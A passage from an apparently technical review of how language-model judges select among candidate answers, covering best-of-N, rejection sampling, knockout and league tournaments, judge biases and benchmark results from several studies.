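Here ψ(F) is the chance that another candidate scores below that threshold. Raising it to the power N − 1 gives the chance that all the others do, and the integral averages this over the scores an incorrect candidate can get. The term after the minus sign is the chance that an incorrect candidate wins. For N = 2, only the area under the curve matters, which is 0.92 for the strict judge and 0.90 for the lenient one.

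Rejection sampling makes better use of the same number of draws. With the strict judge, it reaches 69% with 3.8 draws on average, while best-of-4 reaches 52%. Best-of-4 always stops after four candidates, and 30% of the time none of them scores above 0. Rejection sampling stops as soon as the judge accepts a candidate, which leaves more draws for the times when the first few are rejected. Dorner and colleagues proved that this advantage holds for any judge with a concave ROC curve, one that gets steadily less steep from left to right. But the developer can't fix the number of draws for each problem in advance or easily generate the candidates in parallel.

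The table also shows why a small trial is a poor predictor of how a large search will perform. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the curve, the results up to any budget are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. Even with a concave curve, accuracy that is still rising at the end of a trial could soon level off or keep rising to 100%.

They tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models, scoring each answer from 0 to 10 five times and taking the average. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, several judges gave almost identical best-of-N results up to three candidates and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as judges at low budgets but differed at higher ones. For single questions, the formulas matched the simulated accuracy closely. But the ROC curve and the simulation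 both came from the same 1,000 answers, so the match is stronger evidence that the formulas are correct than that a developer could use them to forecast results on new answers.

### Answers that fool the judge

When the curve is concave, answers with higher scores are always more likely to be correct. Best-of-N can get worse with more candidates when the curve is not concave and the judge gives its highest scores to wrong answers.

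Suppose that 20% of candidates are correct and score 9, 1% are wrong but so persuasive that the judge always gives them 10, and the rest score lower. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer only if the pool contains a correct candidate and no persuasive wrong one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N. That is 81% for 10 candidates, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. The larger pools almost certainly contain many correct answers, but they are also more likely to contain a persuasive wrong one that outscores them.

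Averaging several scores doesn't help against a wrong answer that scores 10 every time. Raising the minimum accepted score from 9 to 10 lowers accuracy from 95% to 0%.

The answers a scoring method ranks highest can be more accurate than a judge's selections on one task and less accurate on another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined Weaver, which combines many imperfect verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when selecting by judge verdicts. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per candidate.

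### A good correlation with poor selection

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset. This can make a judge look much better at selection than it is. For example, a judge might give 90 to all four good answers to an easy prompt and 35 to all four poor answers to a hard one. Its scores will correlate well with the reference scores, but they don't help choose among the four answers to either prompt.

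Landesberg measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers per prompt from variants of Llama and GPT-5 as the judge. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all answers, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, and none of that variance helps to choose among answers to the same prompt.

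To express the cost, Landesberg uses recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, where random choice would manage about 25%.

Ties were part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt got the same score 66.5% of the time, and at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. Averaging five of the judge's scores per answer on 500 prompts reduced those top ties from 99% to 29% but recovered little of the missing accuracy, which rose from 48.4% to 51.4%.

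Landesberg also rounded the scores to a 20-step scale, saw no change in recovery, and concluded that coarse scores are not the full explanation. That test is weak evidence, because rounding removes little detail when the judge already uses about 20 values. The averaging test supports the conclusion better.

The 21% figure depends heavily on the judge. On a shared set of 500 prompts, recovery across five judges ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. All five still had a higher correlation across prompts than within them. The reference scores came with the data, and Landesberg acknowledges that they are only a proxy for quality. But on 512 maths prompts, where each answer is either right or wrong, recovery was also low, at 30%.

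### What direct comparison changed

In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison by GPT-5 removed most of the ties and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. On 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not. Direct comparison gave a verdict on 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often detect a difference that its scores did not show.

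The overall recovery is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Accuracy was 66.3% for pairs with the smallest gaps in quality and 94.1% for those with the largest.

That advantage did not hold when the judges compared every pair among four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from separate scores, which used less than half as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 68.6% from comparisons and 79.8% from separate scores. Recovery from GPT-5's separate scores was only 21.0% in the main study, so the 40-prompt result should carry little weight. The two experiments still show that success on isolated pairs doesn't guarantee a better choice from a larger pool.

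### Landesberg's audit and its limits

Landesberg recommends testing a judge on the decision it will make in use. The developer should collect several answers to each prompt, as similar to one another as those in the real system, and report the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate, recovery, and how often the judge picks the best answer. Including obviously bad answers makes the judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added one per prompt, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers.

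Rescaling the scores to match the reference values does little to improve selection, because a rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order can't change which one comes first. Across the five judges, rescaling improved the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged.

For best-of-4, Landesberg estimates that recovering 25% takes a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.17, recovering 50% takes 0.42, and recovering 75% takes 0.76. These thresholds look optimistic, since GPT-5 recovered only 21% with a correlation of 0.27, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered 43.6% with a correlation of 0.47. Measuring recovery directly is safer than inferring it from the correlation.

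The main gap in the evidence about search is that the large benchmark mixed answers from different models and prompts. A pilot closer to normal best-of-N drew four samples from a single generator, and recovery was only 2.2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70. But the pilot had only 24 prompts and used another language model's scores as the reference.

The audit also needs trustworthy reference labels, and its results apply to one combination of judge and generator. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that, at the same threshold, 16 of 19 trained scoring models passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. The difference disappeared when each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who changes the generator should therefore measure the judge again.

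### Replacing the current best

Rejection sampling can also use pairwise comparisons instead of scores. The judge compares each new candidate with the current best answer, and whichever it picks becomes the current best. This takes only one comparison per new candidate, and the search can stop at any time.

Suppose the judge's per-match accuracy is q, with independent errors on each call. A correct answer replaces an incorrect one with probability p·q per draw, and an incorrect answer replaces a correct one with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). In the long run these two kinds of replacement balance, so the chance that the current best is correct approaches

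p·q / (p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is the acceptance formula with q in place of the TPR and 1 − q in place of the FPR. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.9, the limit is again 69%. A correct answer has to win a comparison against every later candidate, and a judge that is wrong 10% of the time will eventually reject it. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts raises the limit to 90%, as before. In a knockout tournament, the winner would have to win only about log₂ N comparisons, but the guarantees depend on further assumptions.

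If the current best candidate always appears first in the prompt, the judge's position bias becomes a bias for or against replacing it. Switching the candidates' positions can reduce this bias.

If a judge is stable but has cyclic preferences, the order of the draws can determine which answer is selected. In the cycle from the counting problem, the judge prefers A (400, correct) to B (301), B to C (900), and C to A. With one draw of each, the search works like the three-candidate knockout, and the answer drawn last always wins because it skips the first comparison. The order A, B, C therefore returns 900, and the order B, C, A returns 400.

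Drawing more candidates doesn't make the selection settle on one answer, because the generator keeps producing the answer that beats the current best. Only C can replace A, only A can replace B, and only B can replace C. If the generator writes A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, then in the long run the current best is A 19% of the time, B 48% and C 32%. A, the correct answer, is therefore selected slightly less often than it would be in a single random draw. If B and C swap frequencies, A's share rises to 32%, because the answer that beats it is now rarer. Without the cycle, A would beat both of the others and stay the current best once drawn, so accuracy after ten draws would be 89%.

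A stricter rule would let a new candidate replace the current choice only if it beats every earlier candidate. This stops the endless replacement, but the result still depends on the order in which candidates are compared. Among A, B and C, the winner of the first comparison keeps its place because the third candidate always loses to one of the first two.

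## Knockout and league selection: what the guarantees assume

In the earlier example, a search that kept only its current best answer levelled off at 69% accuracy. A knockout tournament can exceed that. With the same generator (right 20% of the time) and the same judge (right 90% of the time), a knockout among 64 candidates returns a correct answer 99% of the time.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Simple and Provable Scaling Law for the Test-Time Compute* that, under certain assumptions, the accuracy of a knockout approaches 100% as the search grows. They proved a similar result for a league, in which each candidate meets several opponents and the one with the highest win rate becomes the answer.

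### The knockout algorithm

The generator writes N candidates independently. The system pairs them at random, and the judge compares each pair K times. The candidate that wins more than half of the comparisons advances, with ties broken arbitrarily, and the rounds continue until one candidate is left. This takes N calls to the generator and K(N − 1) to the judge. The matches in a round can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows only with the number of rounds, log₂ N.

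The guarantee needs two things to be true of the problem being solved:

- The generator writes a correct candidate with some probability p above 0.
- For every mixed pair (one correct candidate and one incorrect), the judge picks the correct one with probability at least c, where c is above 0.5.

Chen and colleagues then prove that

P(wrong answer) ≤ (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that the generator never writes a correct candidate. The second comes from following one correct candidate's path through the bracket to the final. At each match on the path, suppose the candidate arriving from the previous round is correct. If its opponent is also correct, the winner is correct whatever the judge decides. If the opponent is incorrect, the majority of the K verdicts favors it with probability at most e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality,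 which bounds the chance that the average of independent trials strays far from its expected value. The path has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, and adding up the bounds for each match gives the second term.

The bound is very conservative. For p = 0.2, c = 0.7 and 64 candidates, it requires K = 60, or 3,844 calls, to guarantee 95% accuracy. A more exact calculation shows that K = 5 is enough.

### Success round by round

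Chen and colleagues' other knockout theorem keeps K fixed and lets N grow. Let p now be the chance that a candidate in the current round is correct, and c the chance that the majority verdict on a mixed pair is right. Two candidates that meet come from separate parts of the bracket, so they are independent. The winner is correct if both are correct, which has probability p², or if the pair is mixed, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the judge gets it right:

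p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)c = p + (2c − 1)(p − p²)

If c is above 0.5, each round raises p. While p is below 50%, each round multiplies it by at least 1 + (c − 0.5). Once p is above 50%, each round multiplies the chance of failure by at most 1 − (c − 0.5). The chance of success therefore approaches 100% as rounds are added, even if K stays fixed.

The table starts from p = 0.2 and assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every mixed pair and that its errors are independent across calls.

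| Candidates | 70% accurate, K = 1 | 70% accurate, K = 5 | 45% accurate, K = 1 | 45% accurate, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 31% | 18% | 17% |
| 4 | 34% | 45% | 17% | 14% |
| 8 | 43% | 62% | 15% | 12% |
| 16 | 53% | 78% | 14% | 10% |
| 32 | 63% | 89% | 13% | 8% |
| 64 | 72% | 96% | 12% | 7% |

For the 70% judge, repeating comparisons achieves high accuracy with far fewer calls than adding candidates. With K = 5, 64 candidates reach 96% in 379 calls, while K = 1 requires 2,048 candidates and 4,095 calls to reach 97%. For the 45% judge, adding either repeats or candidates makes the result worse.

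A developer who doesn't know the budget in advance can build the knockout in stages. Chen and colleagues suggest running a tournament among four candidates and, if time allows, a second among four new ones, then comparing the two winners. Later batches have to keep doubling in size. If they stay at four, the process becomes the current-best search again, with stronger challengers, and selection with the 90%-accurate judge levels off at about 90%.

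### Wrong answers that beat correct ones

A real judge's accuracy varies from pair to pair, and in Landesberg's test of direct comparisons it was lowest for answers close in quality. The theorem depends on the judge's accuracy on the mixed pair it judges worst, so its average accuracy over pairs can be badly misleading.

Suppose the generator writes the correct answer A 20% of the time, a persuasive wrong answer B 20% of the time, and a weak wrong answer C 60% of the time. The judge prefers A to C and B to C in 90% of comparisons, but prefers A to B in only 30%. On a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, it is right 75% of the time, well above the threshold. With K = 1, the knockout's accuracy rises from 20% to 34% with four candidates, then falls to 14% with 64. The early rounds eliminate most copies of C, so in later rounds A is compared with B more often and usually loses.

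This judge ranks B above A and A above C without any cycle, so a low cycle rate is no evidence that a judge meets the assumption.

A cycle that contains both correct and incorrect candidates always breaks the assumption, because an incorrect candidate beats a correct one somewhere in it. A cycle among only incorrect candidates doesn't break the assumption, and it makes no difference which of them advances, because the recursion has no term for matches between two incorrect candidates.

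Chen and colleagues point out that c is above 0.5 in any Bradley-Terry model that gives correct answers higher strengths than incorrect ones. Assuming such a model is stronger than the theorem requires, because it also rules out the harmless cycles.

The assumption is about the judge's underlying probabilities, so a cycle in a single set of verdicts doesn't prove that the judge violates it, because the cycle may be due to chance.

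A persistent cycle can make accuracy rise and fall as N grows. This happens with the stable cyclic judge from the counting problem when the generator writes the correct answer, A, 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. The knockout returns A 15% of the time with four candidates, 53% with 64, 82% with 256 and 21% with 4,096. B gains first because it beats the common answer C, then A gains by beating B, and then C recovers by beating A. A developer who tested only up to 256 candidates would expect accuracy to keep rising with more.

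The winner from a given pool also depends on the bracket. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) describes a 2010 theorem by Vassilevska Williams about "kings". A player x is a king if, for every player y that beats x, x beats some player z that beats y. If a king also beats at least half of the other players, some bracket makes it the winner. An incorrect candidate that meets these conditions can therefore win under an unlucky draw, even if a correct candidate in the pool would beat it.

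### Fresh errors and fixed errors

Long before language models, computer scientists studied both errors that change from call to call and errors that stay the same.

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) assumes that every comparison is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, independently of earlier comparisons. It shows that finding the best of N items with failure probability at most Q then takes on the order of N log(1/Q) comparisons. Repeating every comparison equally often would take on the order of N log(N/Q).

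The saving comes from putting more repetitions in the later rounds. One of their algorithms plays one game per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. The number of matches halves every round, so the total stays below 3N games. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) uses the same idea to find an item that is close to the best.

Chen and colleagues use the same K in every round, but the older schedule, in which K rises over the rounds, does better in the example above. With p = 0.2, 64 candidates and a judge that is right 70% of the time, using three comparisons per match takes 189 judge calls and reaches 90% accuracy. The older schedule takes 177 calls and reaches 97%.

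Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, studied sorting when each pair of items has one verdict, which may be wrong, and repeating the comparison gives the same verdict. No method can then reliably recover the true order of a long list, because the only direct evidence about two neighbouring items is a single noisy verdict. But with high probability, the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts puts every item within a distance proportional to log n of its true place, where n is the number of items.

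Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, give a fast algorithm with the same accuracy and note that no algorithm can guarantee a maximum error smaller by more than a constant factor. When choosing one answer, an error of a few places at the top does no harm if the pool has many correct candidates, but the search may miss the correct answer if there is only one.

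In a knockout, no two candidates meet twice, so when each pair is judged once (K = 1), fixed errors that are independent from pair to pair reduce accuracy exactly as much as fresh ones. With 64 candidates, a judge that is right 70% of the time reaches 72% accuracy in both cases. Judging each pair five times (K = 5) raises accuracy to 96% if the errors are fresh but leaves it at 72% if they are fixed.

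Language-model judges may make a worse kind of error, in which the same flaw affects many pairs. Braverman and Mossel say their proofs extend to errors that are not independent, provided each verdict is more likely right than wrong whatever the other verdicts are. A judge that favours long answers can fail this condition, because once a long wrong answer has beaten three short correct ones, it will probably beat a fourth.

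### The league algorithm

In the league, the judge compares each candidate with K randomly chosen opponents, and the system returns the candidate with the highest share of wins. A full round robin is one version.

The assumption is about a candidate's average win rate, its chance of winning one comparison against a new random answer from the same generator. With some probability s above 0, the generator must write a strong correct answer, meaning one whose average win rate exceeds that of every incorrect answer by at least a margin Δ. Chen and colleagues prove that

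P(wrong answer) ≤ (1 − s)^N + 2N·e^(−KΔ²/8) + 2N·e^(−(N − 1)Δ²/8)

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no strong correct answer. The next covers sampling error in the comparisons, and the last covers a pool whose mix of answers is not typical of the generator. If each of these two errors shifts every win rate by less than Δ/4, every estimated win rate is within Δ/2 of its true value, and a strong correct answer ranks above all the incorrect ones.

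This bound is even looser than the one for the knockout. With Δ = 0.2, it guarantees 95% accuracy only with about 2,300 or more candidates, however many comparisons the judge makes. With 16 candidates, the number in Chen and colleagues' league experiments, the bound is above 1 for every possible Δ and so guarantees nothing. The theorem shows that the method converges, but it doesn't help in deciding how large a search should be.

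The league can tolerate some persistent errors because one loss doesn't eliminate a candidate. With the same 70% judge, whose errors are fixed but independent from pair to pair, and p = 0.2, correct candidates win 66% of their comparisons on average and incorrect ones 46%. In a full round robin among 64 candidates, chance moves each win rate by only about 6 points, so the top candidate is almost always correct. The knockout's winner was correct 72% of the time, but the knockout needed 63 comparisons and the round robin needs 2,016.

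A league may return the correct answer even when the judge's preferences form a harmful cycle. If the generator writes A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%, the stable cyclic judge gives A an average win rate of 60%, B 55% and C 35%. A, the correct answer, wins because it beats B, the most common answer. If B and C swap frequencies, A falls to 40% and B wins the league with 65%.

### When only one assumption holds

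Chen and colleagues give two small examples in which one algorithm has a guarantee and the other doesn't. In both, only A is correct, and the generator produces A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. When two identical answers are compared, each wins half the time.

| | Only the league's assumption holds | Only the knockout's assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A to B | 40% | 60% |
| Judge prefers A to C | 90% | 60% |
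| Judge prefers B to C | 50% | 90% |
| Average win rate of A | 72% | 58% |
| Average win rate of B | 52% | 72% |
| Average win rate of C | 42% | 40% |

In the first example, A usually loses to B but has the best overall record because it does so well against the common answer C. A large enough league will return A. A knockout with single comparisons reaches 63% accuracy with 64 candidates, then slowly declines with more candidates as B wins more often. The knockout can therefore still be useful at moderate sizes without the guarantee.

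The league's advantage here depends on the generator's other answers. If B made up 60% of the answers and C 20%, A and B would have the same average win rate, 52%.

In the second example, A beats each of the others more often than not, so the knockout's accuracy approaches 100%, but slowly. With 64 candidates and K = 1, it is 44%. A large league almost always returns B, which loses to A slightly more often than it wins but beats C far more often than A does. This is again the difference between Copeland and Borda.

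The league's guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. In another example, A and B each make up a share α of the answers, and both beat C 90% of the time. Their win rates differ only because of the rare comparisons where the opponent is A or B, and the margin is Δ = 2α(c − 0.5), where c is the chance that the judge prefers A to B. With c = 0.7 and α = 0.05, Δ is 0.02. With only A and B in the pool, it would be 0.2. Because the bound depends on Δ², a margin ten times smaller requires at least a hundred times as many comparisons per candidate.

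### Experiments with older models

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, an equal mixture of those two, GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The same models wrote and judged the answers. They all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the accuracy figures are out of date.

On GPQA, the knockout raised the mixture's accuracy from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On GPQA-diamond, a harder subset, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. Accuracy also rose on MATH-500 and on a sample of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects.

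With the same number of candidates, the knockout beat majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, for every model except Llama. It makes more calls, but for the mixture, a knockout over eight candidates (about 40 calls) did better than a majority vote over 64. Majority voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, but the knockout can still select a rare correct answer if the judge picks it over the wrong ones.

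To check the theory, Chen and colleagues estimated p and c for each GPQA question, giving more weight to comparisons from later rounds, where the surviving candidates tend to be stronger. Then they reran the mixture on the questions where some but not all candidates were correct and the estimate of c was above 0.5. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as N grew, but still levelled off below 100%, which they attributed to errors in the estimates. Stricter cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 brought it closer to 100%. The test is fair because it used new trials, but a developer without the correct answers can't identify these questions.

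The gains also varied by subject. In engineering, all three Llama and Qwen set-ups clearly improved, but in philosophy the Llama-only set-up improved more than the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that placing two chains of reasoning side by side helps the judge find a mistake, but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The mixture did better than either model alone as N grew. If one model has a c of 0.7 on a question and the other is guessing, with a c of 0.5, splitting the comparisons equally gives an average of 0.6, which still meets the assumption. Mixing can do harm if the second model is worse than guessing. A c of 0.2 would bring the average down to 0.45, which no longer meets the assumption.

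Increasing K made little difference once the comparisons covered both answer orders and, for the mixture, both models. The judge ran at a temperature of 0.1, so further calls mostly repeated earlier verdicts. In earlier experiments on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.8, accuracy rose with K. As the theory predicts, repetition helped when the judge's verdicts varied. Most of the errors that remained at low temperature recurred when the comparison was repeated.

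With 16 candidates, the league raised the mixture's accuracy on GPQA from 45% to 53%. Accuracy stopped improving once each candidate faced about four or five opponents, so a full round robin was unnecessary. Given the same candidates, the league sometimes did slightly better than the knockout and sometimes slightly worse.

Chen and colleagues ran each algorithm only once per model and dataset and report no error bars. They averaged the results for small N over many parts of the same tournament, but the result for the largest N, which matters most for a claim about scaling, comes from a single run. They also counted an answer as correct if it chose the right option, even when the reasoning was wrong. This inflates the estimate of p. It also lowers the estimate of c, because a judge that reads the reasoning may rightly prefer another candidate.

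Later systems also limit the number of opponents. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) groups programs that behave alike, matches a representative of each group against a fixed number of random opponents, and ranks the groups by wins. With so few matches, a weak candidate can rank too high because it faced weak opponents, a problem that Zhou and colleagues address with their Bradley-Terry fit.

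## Pairwise tournaments with 2025 and 2026 models: the aspect-wise method

In Chen and colleagues' knockout, repeating a comparison at low temperature mostly returned the same verdict. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du ask five different questions about each pair instead of repeating one question five times. They also test newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

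### How a match works

The generator writes eight candidates, which enter a knockout. In each match, five judges, all the same language model with different instructions, compare the two candidates on one aspect each. For competition maths, the aspects are mistakes, overall quality and clarity, domain knowledge, edge cases and the handling of units. For the other tasks, logic and factual accuracy replace some of these.

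Each judge compares the pair in both orders and may answer "no preference". If it picks the same candidate both times, that candidate gets the judge's vote. If the two verdicts disagree, a coin flip decides the vote. The candidate with more votes advances, and a coin flip also breaks ties.

In one match on a geometry problem, the correct solution advanced by three votes to one. The edge-cases judge voted for the wrong solution after accepting a false ratio in it, and the units judge abstained.

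Settling contradictory verdicts by coin flip can overturn the majority among consistent judges. Suppose two judges consistently pick A, one consistently picks B, and the other two reverse their verdicts when the order of A and B is swapped. Both coin flips favour B 25% of the time, and B then wins three votes to two. If those two judges abstained, A would always win. Guan and Du specify the coin flip in their method but write in an appendix that they discard order-dependent verdicts, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

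### Results on five tasks

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5-mini judged those of GPT-5.2 and the small model Qwen3-8B. The five tasks were:

- AIME and HMMT, with 150 and 93 competition maths problems
- HLE, 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields
- chess validity, where the model must complete the last move of a game legally
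- chess optimality, where it must find White's best move and the chess engine Stockfish scores the position in pawns

Guan and Du compared their method with majority voting, a trained scoring model and approval voting. In approval voting, the same five aspect judges accept or reject each candidate separately, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

The aspect-wise method did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and task. The exception was chess validity with Gemini, where majority voting solved one more problem out of 300. The table gives the gains in percentage points, or in pawns for chess optimality, with 95% intervals in brackets.

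| Task and generator | Aspect-wise result | Gain over majority voting | Gain over approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.00% | 1.33 (−0.67 to 3.33) | 1.33 (−0.67 to 4.00) |
| AIME, GPT-5.2 | 82.67% | 16.67 (10.67 to 22.67) | 4.67 (1.33 to 10.67) |
| HMMT, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.84% | 4.30 (1.08 to 8.61) | 4.30 (0.00 to 9.68) |
| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 39.78% | 12.90 (4.30 to 21.51) | 3.23 (−1.08 to 8.60) |
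| HLE, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.67% | 1.67 (0.33 to 4.33) | 3.33 (0.66 to 6.00) |
| HLE, GPT-5.2 | 15.00% | 3.00 (1.00 to 5.33) | 2.33 (0.67 to 4.67) |
| Chess validity, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.67% | −0.33 (−2.00 to 1.33) | 1.33 (0.33 to 3.00) |
| Chess validity, GPT-5.2 | 70.00% | 17.33 (12.67 to 22.67) | 8.00 (4.33 to 12.67) |
| Chess optimality, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.166 | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.26) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.28) |
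| Chess optimality, GPT-5.2 | 1.982 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.24) |

The gain over approval voting is the better test of pairwise judging, because both methods use the same judges and aspects. Its interval lies above zero in seven of ten cases. The intervals come from resampling the problems, so they don't cover the variation from drawing new candidates or a new bracket. With Qwen3-8B, the method solved 31.33% of AIME problems and approval voting solved 28.67%, but these results have no intervals.

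The chess optimality averages are hard to interpret because a forced mate counts as 100 pawns. One mate among 300 positions shifts the average by a third of a pawn, more than any gain in the table. The intervals are too narrow for one such position to explain the gains, but mates may account for much of the difference between the two generators' averages.

Approval voting may do worse because judges approve too many wrong solutions. On their 500 pairs of programs, Zhou and colleagues found that a judge reading solutions separately recognised 96.4% of the correct ones but only 62.2% of the wrong ones. Their 59% accuracy for separate judging counts a pair as a success only if both labels are right. If a coin flip settled the pairs with two equal labels, separate judging would pick the correct solution about 79% of the time. Direct comparison picked it 86% of the time, so its advantage for selection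 was about 7 points, compared with 27 in the published figures.

The aspect-wise method also worked when a small model judged its own answers. GPT-5-mini reached 64.67% on AIME this way, compared with 57.33% for approval voting and 53.33% for majority voting.

### How consistent the judges were

Guan and Du measured how often the five-judge vote picked the correct candidate when the other was incorrect. They also measured how often a single judge preferred whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

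| Task | Per-match accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Per-match accuracy, GPT-5.2 | First candidate preferred, Gemini 3.1 Pro | First candidate preferred, GPT-5.2 | First candidate preferred, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 89.5% | 85.6% | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| HMMT | 85.2% | 82.9% | 49% | 35% | 68% |
| HLE | 83.7% | 78.4% | 48% | 33% | 54% |
| Chess validity | 92.3% | 87.9% | 49% | 35% | 46% |
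| Chess optimality | – | – | 44% | 36% | 46% |

The direction of the position bias depended on the generator. On HMMT, GPT-5-mini preferred the first candidate 35% of the time when comparing solutions by GPT-5.2 and 68% when comparing solutions by Qwen3-8B. A correction fitted to one generator could therefore make the bias worse with another. Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders avoids this problem.

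The bias was strong enough that the coin toss decided many votes. A judge that picks the same solution in both orders chooses the first place once and the second place once. A first-place rate of 32% therefore means that at least 36% of verdicts depended on the order, provided the rate excludes abstentions. Many of these verdicts probably concerned two correct solutions, where it doesn't matter which one advances. A rate near 50% wouldn't prove that a judge is consistent, since it could favour the first place on some pairs and the second on others.

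Each aspect judge's preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of triples, compared with 75% for a judge that chooses at random and never abstains. For both models, the edge-cases judge was the least consistent. Eight candidates form 56 triples, so each aspect judge averaged about one to six violations per problem.

But the knockout uses the votes of five judges, and votes can form a cycle even if every judge is transitive, which is known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose one judge ranks the candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, a third ranks them C, A, B, and the other two abstain. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Guan and Du give transitivity rates only for single judges, so the rate for the combined votes could be higher or lower.

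They also reran each knockout with five random brackets. With GPT-5.2, accuracy ranged from 80.67% to 84.00% on AIME and from 68.67% to 71.33% on chess validity. They call this variation small relative to the differences between methods. That is true for most tasks but not for HMMT with GPT-5.2, where accuracy ranged from 36.56% to 40.86% and the worst bracket only equalled approval voting. The average over the five brackets was 38.06%, which reduces the gain over approval voting from 3.2 points to 1.5.

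### Whether the tournament format matters

Guan and Du's test on chess validity with GPT-5.2 suggests that the choice of tournament matters, although they conclude that it barely does. In the Swiss format, candidates play three rounds against others with similar records, and the one with the best record wins. In double elimination, a candidate leaves after its second loss.

| Selection method | Comparisons among 8 candidates | Accuracy |
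|---|---|---|
| Single candidate, no selection | 0 | 57.33% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.00% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.33% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.33% |
| Round robin, Copeland winner | 28 | 75.67% |
| Perfect selector | – | 80.00% |

The knockout scores 10 percentage points below a perfect selector, and the round robin scores 5.67 points above the knockout. The knockout achieves 56% of the possible gain over a single candidate, and the round robin achieves 81%. The difference between them is 17 problems out of 300, on one task with one generator, and it has no confidence interval. It is still larger than the gain over approval voting in seven of the eight combinations of task and generator scored in percentage points, so it is hard to call negligible.

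Comparing the five random brackets with each other can't reveal this loss, because all five are knockouts. Lucky and unlucky draws roughly cancel over 300 problems, but the loss from eliminating a candidate after one defeat remains. Even the best bracket, at 71.33%, is well below the round robin.

A lone correct candidate among the eight must win three matches in a row. If it has an 87.9% chance of winning each match and the matches are independent, it wins all three 68% of the time. With two correct candidates, the chance that one of them wins the tournament rises to 87%, and with three to 94%. In a round robin, a lone correct candidate would win at least six of its seven comparisons 80% of the time, which would usually be enough to finish first. The extra comparisons therefore help most on hard problems, where correct candidates are rare.

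In the test of chess optimality, double elimination was best for Gemini and the knockout was best for GPT-5.2, but the test did not include a round robin. Zhou and colleagues, who rank programs with a Bradley-Terry fit, found that the best number of candidates grew roughly as the 0.6 power of the budget. The number of candidates grows in proportion to the budget in a knockout and as the square root of the budget in a round robin, so the growth they found is closer to that of a round robin.

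With 16 candidates, Guan and Du separated selection failures from problems where the generator wrote no correct candidate. With GPT-5.2 on HMMT, selection failed on only 1.1% of problems. On HLE, 72% of GPT-5.2's pools contained no correct answer, so most errors came from the generator. But in the remaining 28%, the knockout selected a correct answer only about 55% of the time.

### Five aspects against five repetitions

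To test whether the aspects matter, Guan and Du replaced aspect-wise judging with a generic judge that only picks the better solution. They ran the knockout with one verdict per match, and again with a vote over five verdicts.

| Generator and method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess validity | Chess optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
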